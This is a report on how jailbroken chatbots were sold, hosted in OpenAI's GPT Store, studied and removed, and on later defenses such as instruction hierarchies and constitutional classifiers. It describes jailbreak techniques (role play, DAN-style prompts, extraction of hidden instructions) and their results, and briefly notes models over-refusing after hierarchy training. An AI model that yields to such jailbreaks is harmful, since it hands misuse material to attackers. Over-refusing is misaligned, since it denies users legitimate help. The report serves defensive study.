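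### What the underground services charged

Lin and colleagues identified the 14 paid services from 25 advertisements, which they found among 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of advertisements rose from two to 12 during July and August. Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 for a month. Sellers of conventional malware charged more, with one computer worm on an underground forum costing $399.

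The team obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Four of them appear to have been jailbreak prompts wrapped around a commercial model:

- CodeGPT and MakerGPT each cost ten tokens of the internal currency of Hack Forums, the site where their sellers advertised.
- XXXGPT cost $90 a month.
- EscapeGPT cost $64.98 a month.

EscapeGPT ran on its seller's own server, so researchers had to infer which model it used. Its network traffic contained the name of GPT-3.5 and a setting labelled as a jailbreak. The researchers also trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models, and it matched EscapeGPT's answers to GPT-3.5. They extracted part of EscapeGPT's instructions, and the role described there closely resembled a prompt that anyone could copy for free from Jailbreak Chat, so subscribers were apparently paying a monthly fee for something close to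 a free prompt.

Four other services used models that lacked refusal training, so they needed no jailbreak. Three of these depended on the older OpenAI models Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, and stopped working when OpenAI retired both in January 2024. OpenAI quite possibly did not intend to shut down these criminal services. By March, four of the nine services were still accessible, and three of those relied on jailbreak prompts.

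XXXGPT cost more than the free bots on Poe and FlowGPT but performed worse. Only 5% of its replies to requests for malicious code compiled, far below the free bots' averages. Its seller also hosted a free demonstration on Poe, which broke the site's rules but stayed up throughout the eight months researchers monitored it, from July 2023 to March 2024.

Some sellers may have had no product. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained on forums about the first two. WormGPT, the best known of the services, took in $28,325 through its two cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The payments show that people would pay for an unrestricted chatbot, but they are little evidence that buyers received one.

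The material the researchers obtained was mediocre. They had the nine services write 50 programs to exploit two known security flaws. Twenty-two compiled, and none of those worked against the flawed software, though a few programs succeeded against deliberately vulnerable practice systems. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by malicious bots and services, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 came out. The team also looked for its samples among reported malicious code and phishing pages and found no match, although it could compare only a limited set. These results apply to the models of 2023, and better models would have made the same jailbreaks more useful to criminals.

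### Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

OpenAI announced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023, months after Poe and FlowGPT had begun to host similar bots. OpenAI presented them partly as a replacement for the lists of carefully written prompts that many keen users kept and copied into ChatGPT by hand. They could equally save someone with a collection of jailbreaks from pasting them in by hand. In *Exploring GPTs* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison recalls that he first saw custom GPTs as a wrapper around standard GPT-4 with some "pre-baked prompts", but began to see more in the combination of features after trying them.

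The launch of custom GPTs let OpenAI act directly against jailbroken bots. Poe and FlowGPT hosted bots but mostly relied on other companies' models, so OpenAI could retrain GPT-3.5 but could not remove a bot from either site. For custom GPTs, OpenAI ran the model, stored the builder's instructions and controlled the public page. It promised from the start to check bots against its usage policies and gave users a way to report them.

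The GPT Store was due in November 2023 but opened in January 2024, at first only to paying customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, builders who wanted a listing had to make their bot available to everyone and verify either their name or a website. Bots shared only by link did not appear in the store but could still circulate on social media or in Discord groups. OpenAI also planned to pay builders in the United States based on how much people used their bots.

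Most custom GPTs were not public. The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024) reports an outside count of just over 330,000 public GPTs in March, about one in nine of the three million that existed by January. Any survey of the store therefore leaves out most custom GPTs, although the private ones presumably had few users each.

Researchers soon showed that a jailbreak could be built into a custom GPT. In preliminary tests reported in *PANDORA* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), custom GPTs that exploited uploaded files produced forbidden content 64.3% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4, more often than direct attacks did.

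In March 2024 the news site TechCrunch found bots in OpenAI's GPT Store that their builders openly advertised as jailbreaks. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, a summary of TechCrunch's survey published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of them got around OpenAI's guardrails. The store's terms forbade attempts to defeat OpenAI's safeguards, so advertising a bot as a jailbreak broke the rules even if the jailbreak failed. By the time of the summary, the bots that had worked no longer did. The summary describes them as "tamed", which could mean that OpenAI removed the bots, changed the model or added a filter.

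TechCrunch's other examples had little to do with jailbreaks. The second-ranked bot in the Writing category offered to hide machine-written text from detection programs, and many others imitated trademarked characters or real people. Such bots may break the rules without overcoming any refusal training. The survey consists of examples, so we can't use it to estimate how common jailbroken bots were. Later that year, Shen and colleagues conducted a larger search and reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI in one batch. Only some of these would have contained a jailbreak.

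### Godmode GPT

The best-known jailbroken custom GPT appeared on 29 May 2024. An X user called Pliny the Prompter built it, and identifies as a white-hat hacker and "AI red teamer" (someone who attacks AI systems to expose their weaknesses). According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), Pliny made the bot with OpenAI's own editor, and it ran on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model.

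In the announcement on X, Pliny said that Godmode GPT had a built-in jailbreak prompt that got around most guardrails, and offered it to everyone as an "out-of-the-box liberated ChatGPT". Screenshots in the same thread appeared to show the bot explaining how to make methamphetamine and napalm.

The post spread fairly widely on X, and the news site Futurism covered it. Futurism's staff tried the bot while it was online, and it helped them with requests about making a drug and hotwiring a car, according to BGR, a technology news site. Someone had used the hotwiring question to test ChatGPT's guardrails in its first week, eighteen months and several models earlier. With this bot, a visitor could get an answer without pasting in a jailbreak prompt.

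OpenAI told Futurism that it was aware of the bot and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". By then the bot was gone from the ChatGPT website, where it had lasted a few hours.

It is less clear what happened to the jailbreak itself. OpenAI's statement mentioned only the bot, and the company did not answer Futurism's question about how the jailbreak worked. BGR's writer felt sure that OpenAI had also blocked similar instructions in other custom GPTs. This was a guess, though blocking them would have been sensible, since OpenAI presumably had the full text of the jailbreak. Pliny could still have kept a copy.

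The quick removal of Godmode GPT is weak evidence of how OpenAI dealt with less conspicuous bots, because Pliny had announced it to a large audience under a name that advertised its purpose, and a journalist had asked the company about it. The demonstration of XXXGPT stayed up for at least eight months on Poe, which had a different operator, and received far less publicity. Still, Godmode GPT was online for a few hours, so OpenAI's checks had not stopped a jailbroken bot from reaching the public.

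### Custom GPTs that are easy to jailbreak

Pliny made Godmode GPT to defeat the guardrails. A builder who sets up a recipe assistant has no such aim, but a visitor may still be able to use a jailbreak prompt to make it write malware. In that case the builder has broken no rule, and removing the assistant would achieve little because the visitor could use the same prompt on another bot.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) measured how often visitors could do this across 14,904 custom GPTs. They conclude that more than 95% lack adequate protection. They use "exploitable" and "malicious" interchangeably, reasoning that people can misuse both kinds of bot, so a hurried reader could conclude that nearly the whole store was malicious. The tests measured only how the bots responded to visitors' attacks.

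The sample came from a list of 349,000 custom GPTs that someone else had collected from the store by March 2024. The researchers randomly selected 16,717 bots, about 5% of the list, but could no longer open 1,813 of them. That left 14,904, yet the counts in the results add up to only 4,648. The gap seems to come from the two catch-all categories, "Other" and "None", where the team tested only 200 bots each.

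The researchers ran seven tests on each bot. In one, they asked it to reveal its instructions. In three, they used general jailbreak methods (a role-play scene, reverse psychology and a DAN-like prompt called "Do-Everything-Now"), and in the other three they asked for material useful in cybercrime. They then ran the same tests on eight uncustomised OpenAI models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1.

| Test | Custom GPTs that failed | Base models that failed |
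|---|---|---|
| Role play | 96.51% | 4 of 8 |
| Revealing the instructions | 92.90% | 0 of 8 |
| Phishing email | 91.22% | 0 of 8 |
| Social engineering message | 80.08% | 0 of 8 |
| Malicious code | 69.47% | 2 of 8 |
| Reverse psychology | 51.38% | 4 of 8 |
| Do-Everything-Now | 5.98% | 1 of 8 |

(A social engineering message manipulates someone into giving away information or access. The test asked for one tailored to the victim's social media posts.)

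The rates add up to an average of 4.9 failures in seven tests for custom GPTs and 1.4 for the base models, none of which failed more than three. In the seven named categories, 2.47% of the bots failed every test and another 31.36% failed six. Only 20 bots, or 0.47%, passed them all. Ogundoyin and colleagues don't explain how many failures make a bot's protection inadequate, so this breakdown is more informative than the 95% figure.

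They infer that customisation weakens the guardrails, but the evidence varies a lot from test to test. Role play worked on nearly all the custom GPTs, but it also worked on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.5, so the bots may have inherited the weakness. The test on revealing instructions is hard to compare because an uncustomised model has no builder's instructions to reveal, and a bot that repeats its instructions for writing marketing copy hasn't given a forbidden answer in the usual sense. The Do-Everything-Now results point the other way, since GPT-4 failed that test and 94% of the custom GPTs passed.

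Phishing and social engineering provide the strongest evidence. All eight base models refused both requests, and the great majority of the custom GPTs complied. This may be because builders tell their bots to be good at a particular kind of work, and the model gives these instructions more weight than the user's. The differences between categories partly fit this explanation. Programming bots wrote malicious code 88% of the time, compared with 39% for image-generation bots, and writing bots wrote phishing emails most often, at 97%. But programming bots wrote phishing emails 96% of the time, so a bot's speciality can't be the whole explanation.

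A fair test would also need to compare each custom GPT with its own underlying model. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked 135 of the most and least resistant bots which model they used. Eleven did not name one, and the rest named GPT-4 or, more often, GPT-4-turbo, which was not among the eight base models tested. These answers may be wrong, since language models are often mistaken about their own version. Godmode GPT was running on GPT-4o in May 2024. By the time the researchers updated their data on the store in February 2025, many older bots had probably moved to newer models.

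Because the resistant and vulnerable bots named the same models, the researchers attribute the resistance to protections the bots' builders added, such as stricter instructions. That is plausible, but with only 21 fully resistant bots and uncertain information about their models, chance or a difference in the underlying model could also explain some of the cases. Each base model also has only a single pass or fail result for each test, which is weak evidence either way.

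Popular bots were not much safer than less popular ones. Ogundoyin and colleagues ranked the bots by a combination of conversations, reviews and ratings, and found the less popular ones somewhat more vulnerable overall. But the gap was small compared with the differences between attacks, whose success rates ranged from 0.63% to 99.25% among the most popular bots and from 1.87% to 98.19% among the least popular.

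Custom GPTs' instructions are easy to extract, which also matters for bots that people build as jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues later extracted the instructions of the store's most popular bots in more than 80% of attempts, although adding protective wording to reconstructed copies made the attacks less successful. Lin and colleagues had already recovered almost every hidden jailbreak they looked for on Poe and FlowGPT. A visitor who extracts a jailbreak before an operator removes the bot can paste the text into a chat or publish it in a new bot.

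## How OpenAI reviewed and removed GPTs, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI relied on a review system it announced at the GPT Store's launch to deal with bots less conspicuous than Godmode GPT. It promised that both people and automated tools would check the bots.

### Checks, reports and appeals

The fullest description of this system is in OpenAI's transparency report for 2024, which is required by the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. OpenAI says that automated checks run when a builder first makes a bot shareable and again when the builder submits it to the store. The software can block or remove a bot without waiting for a human decision.

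The main tool is a specially trained version of OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that scores text and images for harassment, self-harm, violence and other harmful content. Another classifier looks for bots that imitate known brands. The report doesn't specify whether these classifiers also score the builder's instructions, where a jailbreak prompt would be. Even if they do, they might miss a jailbreak that only orders the model to play a character without rules, since it may contain nothing hateful or violent.

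OpenAI also employs investigators who search for particular kinds of abuse, such as fraud. Users can report a bot from the menu under its name, according to OpenAI's help pages. There is little evidence on how reliably the company handles these reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's EU reporting form with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl and published the result in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. But that test concerned ChatGPT's own answers, not custom GPTs.

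Penalties vary with the severity of the violation and the builder's record. OpenAI can keep a bot off the store's front page, remove it from the store, or block everyone except its builder from using it. OpenAI can also close the accounts of repeat offenders.

The checks have gaps. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* explains that a builder can edit a published bot and apply the changes to the live version. The page mentions automatic checks before wider sharing but not before updates, although at least one builder ran into a check while editing. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI doesn't moderate private GPTs unless the customer asks it to, but this analysis deserves some caution because a language model wrote it.

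OpenAI's Service Terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI May Remove Any GPT Anytime*, allow the company to reject or remove any GPT "at any time for any reason without notice to you". OpenAI's *Usage policies* of November 2026 still forbid "circumventing our safeguards".

Builders can appeal through a link in the notification email or through a web form. During the appeal they can still use the bot privately but can't edit or share it, according to OpenAI's page *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. A builder who thinks the bot needs only a small correction therefore has to choose between correcting it and appealing. In November 2026 the page's paragraph on denied appeals was a copy of the one on approved appeals, so it gave no guidance to builders whose appeals were denied.

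### The search for misused GPTs

Outsiders have only one large measurement of how well this system worked. From 26 March 2024, Shen and colleagues searched the store every two weeks for the 10,000 most common English words and saved the public data on every bot that appeared. When a known bot was missing from the results, their program visited its page to check whether it still existed. The collection grew from 511,479 bots to 755,297 by the sixteenth round, on 23 October.

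The researchers couldn't test so many bots by talking to them, because OpenAI limited each paying account to 40 messages every three hours. At that rate, one account would have needed about six and a half years to send every bot a single message. Instead, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rate each bot's name, description and conversation starters against 11 forbidden purposes that they had compiled from OpenAI's rules. The model gave each bot a risk score from 0 to 1 for each purpose, and the researchers averaged the scores from three attempts.

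To choose a cut-off, two of them labelled 459 bots by hand and compared the results at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Flagged bots that were misused | Misused bots that the scorer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50.3% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 60.4% | 93.9% |
| 0.70 | 74.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.80 | 77.4% | 53.2% |
| 0.90 | 81.4% | 20.8% |

They chose 0.70, which had the best balance between the two columns. The 83.1% is the share of misused GPTs that the method found among the test bots, all of which had scored at least 0.50. That is also why the first row shows 100%. Misused bots with lower scores, such as 0.3, didn't count as misses, so the 83.1% isn't the share of all misused GPTs that the method would find.

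Two reviewers checked each of the 3,166 bots that remained at the 0.70 threshold, and the team kept only those that both considered misused. That left 2,051 GPTs, or 0.27% of the collection, from 1,634 builders. More than a third of the model's candidates failed this check. In a sample of 120 false alarms, 63 bots showed no clear sign of misuse, 26 were meant to prevent it (by detecting scams, for example) and 22 involved games or fiction. The reviewers also disagreed over bots such as "Poison Maker", which had an alarming name but harmless conversation starters.

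Jailbreaking was not one of the 11 purposes, so the 2,051 is not a count of jailbroken GPTs. The researchers also searched the GPTs that scored below the threshold for the word "jailbreak" and found four more that were misused. Three of these had scored 0.69, just below the threshold.

The scorer also missed most bots that hid their purpose, because it used only their public text. The researchers checked 120 random bots that the scorer had passed and found no misuse. But a sample of that size can't rule out a misuse rate of up to about 2.5%, which would be more than 18,000 bots across the rest of the collection.

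A separate scan for dangerous links found some bots whose text looked innocent. The team checked every web domain in the data with VirusTotal, which combines results from more than 92 security vendors, and counted a domain as malicious if at least four vendors rated it so. They found 50 such domains across 446 GPTs. One builder had published 21 bots with names suggesting trading or quantum computing, all linking to a harmless-looking address that forwarded visitors to a suspected phishing site. These bots endangered their visitors, but we can't tell from the links whether the bots' instructions contained a jailbreak.

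### What the misused GPTs answered

Of the 2,051 bots, 1,314 had conversation starters, which Shen and colleagues used to hold 4,579 conversations. They then used another OpenAI model to assess whether each reply answered the question.

| Forbidden purpose | Misused GPTs | Answered without tools | Answered with built-in tools | Answered with an external API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 77.2% | 82.2% | 100% |
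| Fraud | 544 | 58.8% | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| Economic harm | 338 | 77.0% | 92.4% | 64.3% |
| Pornography | 174 | 77.5% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Physical harm | 156 | 72.9% | 76.5% | – |
| Malware | 148 | 83.6% | 90.0% | – |
| Hate speech | 123 | 46.2% | 46.9% | – |
| Privacy violation | 50 | 57.8% | 66.7% | – |
| Political lobbying | 26 | 81.6% | 80.7% | – |
| Government decisions | 8 | 93.8% | – | – |

(Some bots had more than one forbidden purpose, so the counts add up to 2,277. The eleventh purpose, child sexual abuse material, had no confirmed cases. "Economic harm" includes gambling, and "fraud" includes plagiarism.)

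The 79.91% share of bots working without tools includes any bot that responded to at least one starter without using a tool. It overlaps with the 28.39% that used a built-in tool at least once. By conversation, 73.51% involved no tools. Most of these builders apparently relied on their instructions, or on what the model would have answered anyway.

The advantage of external APIs is based on only 49 conversations, across all purposes, that used an external API without a built-in tool. For illegal activity, the gap was 22.81 percentage points (100% versus 77.19%). Bots with external APIs did worse than those with built-in tools on fraud and economic harm, mainly because their connections to outside servers failed.

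These answer rates also lack a baseline, because the researchers didn't put the full set of starters to ordinary ChatGPT. Builders wrote the starters, and some may have been mild. In the one direct comparison they describe, the researchers asked a misused bot and the standard GPT-4o how to cross borders without legal permission. The bot got past the guardrail and answered. They then extracted its instructions and found a DAN prompt, a type of jailbreak then more than a year and a half old. This is only one case, but it fits the result of Wei and colleagues' system-prompt experiment.

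Most misused GPTs had few users. They averaged 361 conversations each, but one for getting machine-written text past detectors had about 300,000, roughly two fifths of all conversations with misused GPTs.

### Removals and the return of Vortex GPT

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of the 1,804 misused GPTs they had found so far. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them, or 73%, had disappeared. This was the largest removal in the eight months of data, and more of the listed GPTs disappeared later. The team reported another 247 on 12 November.

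Many of these bots had been public for months, but OpenAI dealt with most of a long list in two weeks, so finding the bots was probably harder for it than removing them. It may have relied heavily on the researchers' judgement rather than reviewing each bot carefully. Some of the 488 bots that remained after two weeks may still have been under review, or OpenAI may have considered them acceptable. The crawler data don't show whether OpenAI or a builder took a particular bot offline, though builders acting independently are unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop.

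After OpenAI removed a GPT, its builder could publish a new one with a less obvious name. On 31 May 2024, two days after Godmode GPT appeared, a builder published "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]". It disappeared between the crawls of 17 and 31 July, after roughly seven to nine weeks online. On 3 August the same builder published "Vortex GPT", without the word "JAILBROKEN".

Shen and colleagues found only five builders who published another misused GPT after losing one. That suggests republishing was rare, but the researchers could link two GPTs only if both came from the same account and they had classified both as misused. They would have missed a builder who opened a new account or wrote a description bland enough to avoid that classification.

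Of the builders of misused GPTs, 92.35% had made only one. But one account published 97 bots in four hours on 11 January 2024, the day after the store opened, all designed to evade AI detectors. A limit on how fast new accounts could publish might have caught that builder, but it would not have stopped Vortex GPT.

### False alarms and wrongful removals

OpenAI could flag more GPTs automatically, but misused GPTs are so rare in the store that even a fairly accurate checker would mostly flag legitimate ones. Suppose a checker examines all 755,297 GPTs, of which 2,051 are misused, and it catches 83% of the misused ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 83% rate comes from Shen and colleagues' test set and the 1% rate is invented; neither was measured on OpenAI's system.

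- Correct flags: 0.83 × 2,051 ≈ 1,700
- False flags: 0.01 × 753,246 ≈ 7,500

About four in five flags would be wrong. Human review would take around 770 hours at five minutes per flagged bot. Without it, thousands of builders would wrongly lose their bots.

The assumed false-positive rate of 1% may be too high. Shen and colleagues' scorer produced 1,115 candidates that human review did not confirm as misused, about 0.15% of the bots not counted as misused. At that rate, the imaginary checker would make about 1,100 false flags alongside its 1,700 correct ones, so two in five flags would still be wrong. Rerunning the checker after every edit would also give each legitimate bot more chances to be wrongly flagged.

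OpenAI has people review samples of its classifiers' output, but its 2024 report gives no false-flag rate for GPTs. OpenAI reports that a new version of its moderation model, released in September 2024, scored 42% better on an internal test, which combines how much harmful content a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct. Because this is a relative improvement, we can't use it to calculate how many harmless bots the model flags.

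Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that it wrongly removed some GPTs. In January 2024 the builder of a fitness bot wrote in the thread *My GPT* that the bot had disappeared from the store and that OpenAI offered no way to appeal. Changing the name, description and files didn't help. An appeal button appeared on 27 January, and OpenAI restored the bot within two hours of receiving the appeal. The builder blamed a false report by a competitor, while other forum users suspected that the bot had been removed under the rule against tailored health advice. The thread doesn't include an explanation from OpenAI, but the quick reversal suggests that the bot should have stayed up.

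Another case looks more like a classifier error. The builder of a currency-trading bot opened it to make a change and got a flag for hate or violence, according to *False-flag of GPT and unfair removal of GPT from GPT store*. OpenAI restored the bot a few days later, after the builder contacted support. The Moderation API checks for hate and violence, and a tool for analysing exchange rates has little to do with either.

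Some builders never learned what they had done wrong. OpenAI banned one builder's helper for the statistics program Stata for harmful content after people had used it more than 10,000 times. In *My GPT has been banned*, the builder reports receiving only automatic replies and offers to fix the problem if somebody will identify it. The builder in *Who can an established builder contact with issues?* lost a bot that had been in the store unchanged for six months. Another forum user guessed that somebody had reported it, but a new classifier or a stricter reading of the rules could also explain the removal.

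Builders could also wait a long time for the option to appeal. *My GPT "Sprite Me Baby" was taken down* recounts how the maker of an art bot asked for help by email, chat, Discord and the forum before the option appeared. A forum user replied that if 10,000 builders were waiting, reviewing each bot for even 30 seconds would take more than 80 hours. The 10,000 was a guess, but the problem is the same as in the calculation above.

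Not everyone who complained had a good case. The builder in *App Removed from GPT Store* couldn't see which rule "Virtual Sweetheart" had broken, though OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. The bot was still available to anyone with the link. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so we can't use the forum to estimate how often OpenAI made mistakes. The posts do show that some builders got their bots back, and that at least in early 2024 OpenAI was removing bots before it had given their builders a way to appeal.

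### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have reported much higher rates of rule-breaking in the GPT Store than 0.27%, mostly because they counted different things.

| Study | Bots examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297, found with common English words | The public text showed a forbidden purpose | 0.27% |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 | Manual review found misuse | 0.8% |
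| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782, found with keywords such as "girlfriend" and "hacking" | At least one of five answers broke a policy | 58.7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 14,904, drawn at random from a list | The bot lacked adequate protection against attacks | Over 95% |

Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, examined the store in March 2024. Shen and colleagues report that this team reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and found eight that were misused. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35% to 1.6%, if the 1,000 were a random sample. Among 755,297 bots, that would be about 2,600 to 12,000 misused ones. Shen and colleagues counted 2,051, but they discarded every bot on which their reviewers disagreed and describe their count as a lower bound, so the two results aren't far apart.

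The 58.7% figure comes from *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025), which tested how bots behaved rather than how builders described them. The researchers searched the store for words linked to romance, cybersecurity and schoolwork. For each bot they found, they had GPT-4o write five plain requests that would break the relevant policy. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and a single bad answer made a bot non-compliant.

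The share of bots that broke the rules varied by topic, from 98.0% of the romantic bots to about two thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones. The overall figure of 58.7% therefore depends on how many bots of each kind the search returned. It isn't an estimate for the whole store, because the researchers deliberately searched where they expected violations.

The judge's mistakes also add up over five answers. Rodriguez and colleagues compared its verdicts with a person's on 40 answers and found about 97.5% agreement. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 40, a bot that gave five acceptable answers would still have about a 12% chance of failing. Such errors could make up most of the low figure for cybersecurity, though 40 answers are too few to tell. Any violations the judge missed would have lowered the figure.

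Builders didn't cause most of these violations. When Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, GPT-4 received the same verdict as the custom GPT in 93.02% of 688 cases, and GPT-4o did in 92.73%. Where the verdicts for GPT-4 differed, only the custom GPT broke the rules in 34 cases and only GPT-4 did in 14. One popular bot, which its builder advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. Ordinary ChatGPT typically would too, so removing the bot would achieve little.

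This seems to conflict with Ogundoyin and colleagues' view that customisation weakens guardrails, but their best evidence came from phishing and social engineering requests, which the uncustomised models refused. Rodriguez and colleagues mostly found violations where the uncustomised models also complied, so the builder's instructions had few guardrails to weaken. Rodriguez and colleagues also dropped role-play requests from the main test because human reviewers couldn't agree on which answers broke the rules, so their results show little about jailbreaks.

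OpenAI responded differently to the two research teams. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed the company their evidence, and five days later it thanked them and pointed them to the public form for reporting each GPT separately. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported bots disappeared, compared with 1,316 after Shen and colleagues' first report. This may be because Shen and colleagues reported bots whose own descriptions showed a forbidden purpose, which are easier to judge. OpenAI may also have been reluctant to remove bots for behaviour it tolerated in ChatGPT.

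Automated testing of this kind would be cheap for OpenAI. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 bots. At the same price per bot, testing the 755,297 in Shen and colleagues' collection would cost less than $10,000, plus the cost of generating the bots' replies. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that paying a person to spend five minutes on each bot would cost about $1.25 per bot, which would come to over $900,000 for the whole collection. People would still have to review the bots that the automated test flagged, and it would find many violations that OpenAI could fix only by changing the model.

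In October 2025, after these studies, OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different services with one set for all its products. The version in force since 20 November 2026 still forbids academic dishonesty and real-money gambling but no longer mentions romantic companionship. Romantic companionship had the highest violation rate in Rodriguez and colleagues' test, but it might now produce far fewer violations even if the bots gave the same answers.

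### Enforcement figures

OpenAI's general descriptions of its enforcement, including *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026), list restrictions on GPTs as a possible penalty but give no totals. For January to June 2026, the headline figures on its *Trust & transparency* page include 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material and 620 government requests for user data other than content, but not the number of GPTs removed.

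OpenAI publishes more detailed counts for the EU in spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the counts cover GPTs and are broken down by type of violation, method of detection and resulting restriction. It also says that no member state authority ordered OpenAI to act against illegal content or provide information under the law in 2025. Any removals of GPTs that year therefore followed notices from users and outside organisations, or OpenAI's own checks.

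These counts cover only activity relating to users in the EU, so they are not a worldwide total of removed GPTs. They also record actions rather than GPTs, so hiding a GPT and closing its builder's account counts as two. The figures for service suspensions include warnings. The EU has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings stricter transparency duties, according to the legal news service Out-Law News. OpenAI begins retiring custom GPTs in December 2026, so reports under the stricter rules will cover few of them.

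## Filters and retraining as answers to jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI removes a jailbroken GPT, the underlying model does not change, so the same instructions may work in a new bot. A more lasting fix has to change the model or its filters.

Since 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have published four main kinds of defense against jailbreaks. The researchers train the model to rank instructions by source, train classifiers on generated attacks, retrain a filter quickly when a new jailbreak appears, or teach the model to give a safe partial answer instead of refusing.

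### Teaching the model to rank instructions

The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec has no effect until a model has learned to apply it. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the chatbots of the time to a computer on which every program has full control of the machine. Operating systems dealt with that problem by giving programs different privileges. OpenAI proposed giving instructions different privileges too, and training language models to follow the more privileged one when two conflict.

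The researchers generated examples of conflicting instructions at three levels and used them to retrain GPT-3.5, according to a later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

This kind of training should help a recipe assistant resist a visitor's jailbreak, because the visitor ranks below the builder. A jailbreak in the builder's own instructions is harder to stop, because a model trained on only one level of system instructions gives the builder the highest rank. The model can overrule the jailbreak only if it has learned to rank something above the builder, such as OpenAI's root rules.

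The 2025 Model Spec has five levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* points out that, as of June 2026, no published method trained a model on more than three or four levels, and none counted breaking a top-level rule as a worse error than breaking a minor one. The paper proposes a five-level method that does. OpenAI may have better methods that it hasn't published.

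Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, explain why the training is difficult. A model can fail a test of the hierarchy simply because it is bad at following instructions. If a builder asks for answers of exactly 50 words, a user asks for more detail and the model writes 60, we can't tell whether the model put the user's request first or miscounted. Many conflicts are also subtle. A model rewarded for resisting lower-ranked instructions can learn to refuse anything that looks like a conflict, which scores well but makes the chatbot worse.

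Researchers built a training set called IH-Challenge and used it to retrain GPT-5-Mini, generating new attacks during training. They report that the model became more robust.

Instruction ranking applies to every subject, from weapons to homework. But it probably does little to stop a forbidden request written in cipher, because the model may not detect that the request conflicts with a rule.

### From written rules to live blocking

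Anthropic's best-documented repair adds filters around the model without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that guard Claude against universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. A jailbreak that works on only one question in five would therefore be of little use to a novice.

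The developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and common medicines. The allowed list is meant to limit refusals of harmless requests.

A model without refusal training then writes questions across all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and they use a model to devise new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The classifiers are therefore trained on many wordings of the same request. OpenAI's November 2023 patch seems to have lacked this kind of training, since a few misspellings were enough to weaken it.

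From this material the developers train an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. In simplified form, its training minimises

λ·P + Σₜ E(y, pₜ)

where P is the classifier's error in predicting the text itself, λ is a weight, y is 1 if the finished answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and E is the error in that estimate. Because the sum runs over every position in the answer, a classifier that recognises a harmful answer only at the last word does badly. This matters in use. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the service stops the answer, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

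When a new danger comes up, the developers can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without touching Claude itself.

### What the red teamers got through

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

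None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. By that standard, nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail and pooled each person's submissions, the best red teamer got answers to six. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

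Many of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some red teamers reworded a question until it was more or less harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain the expected phrases. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest.

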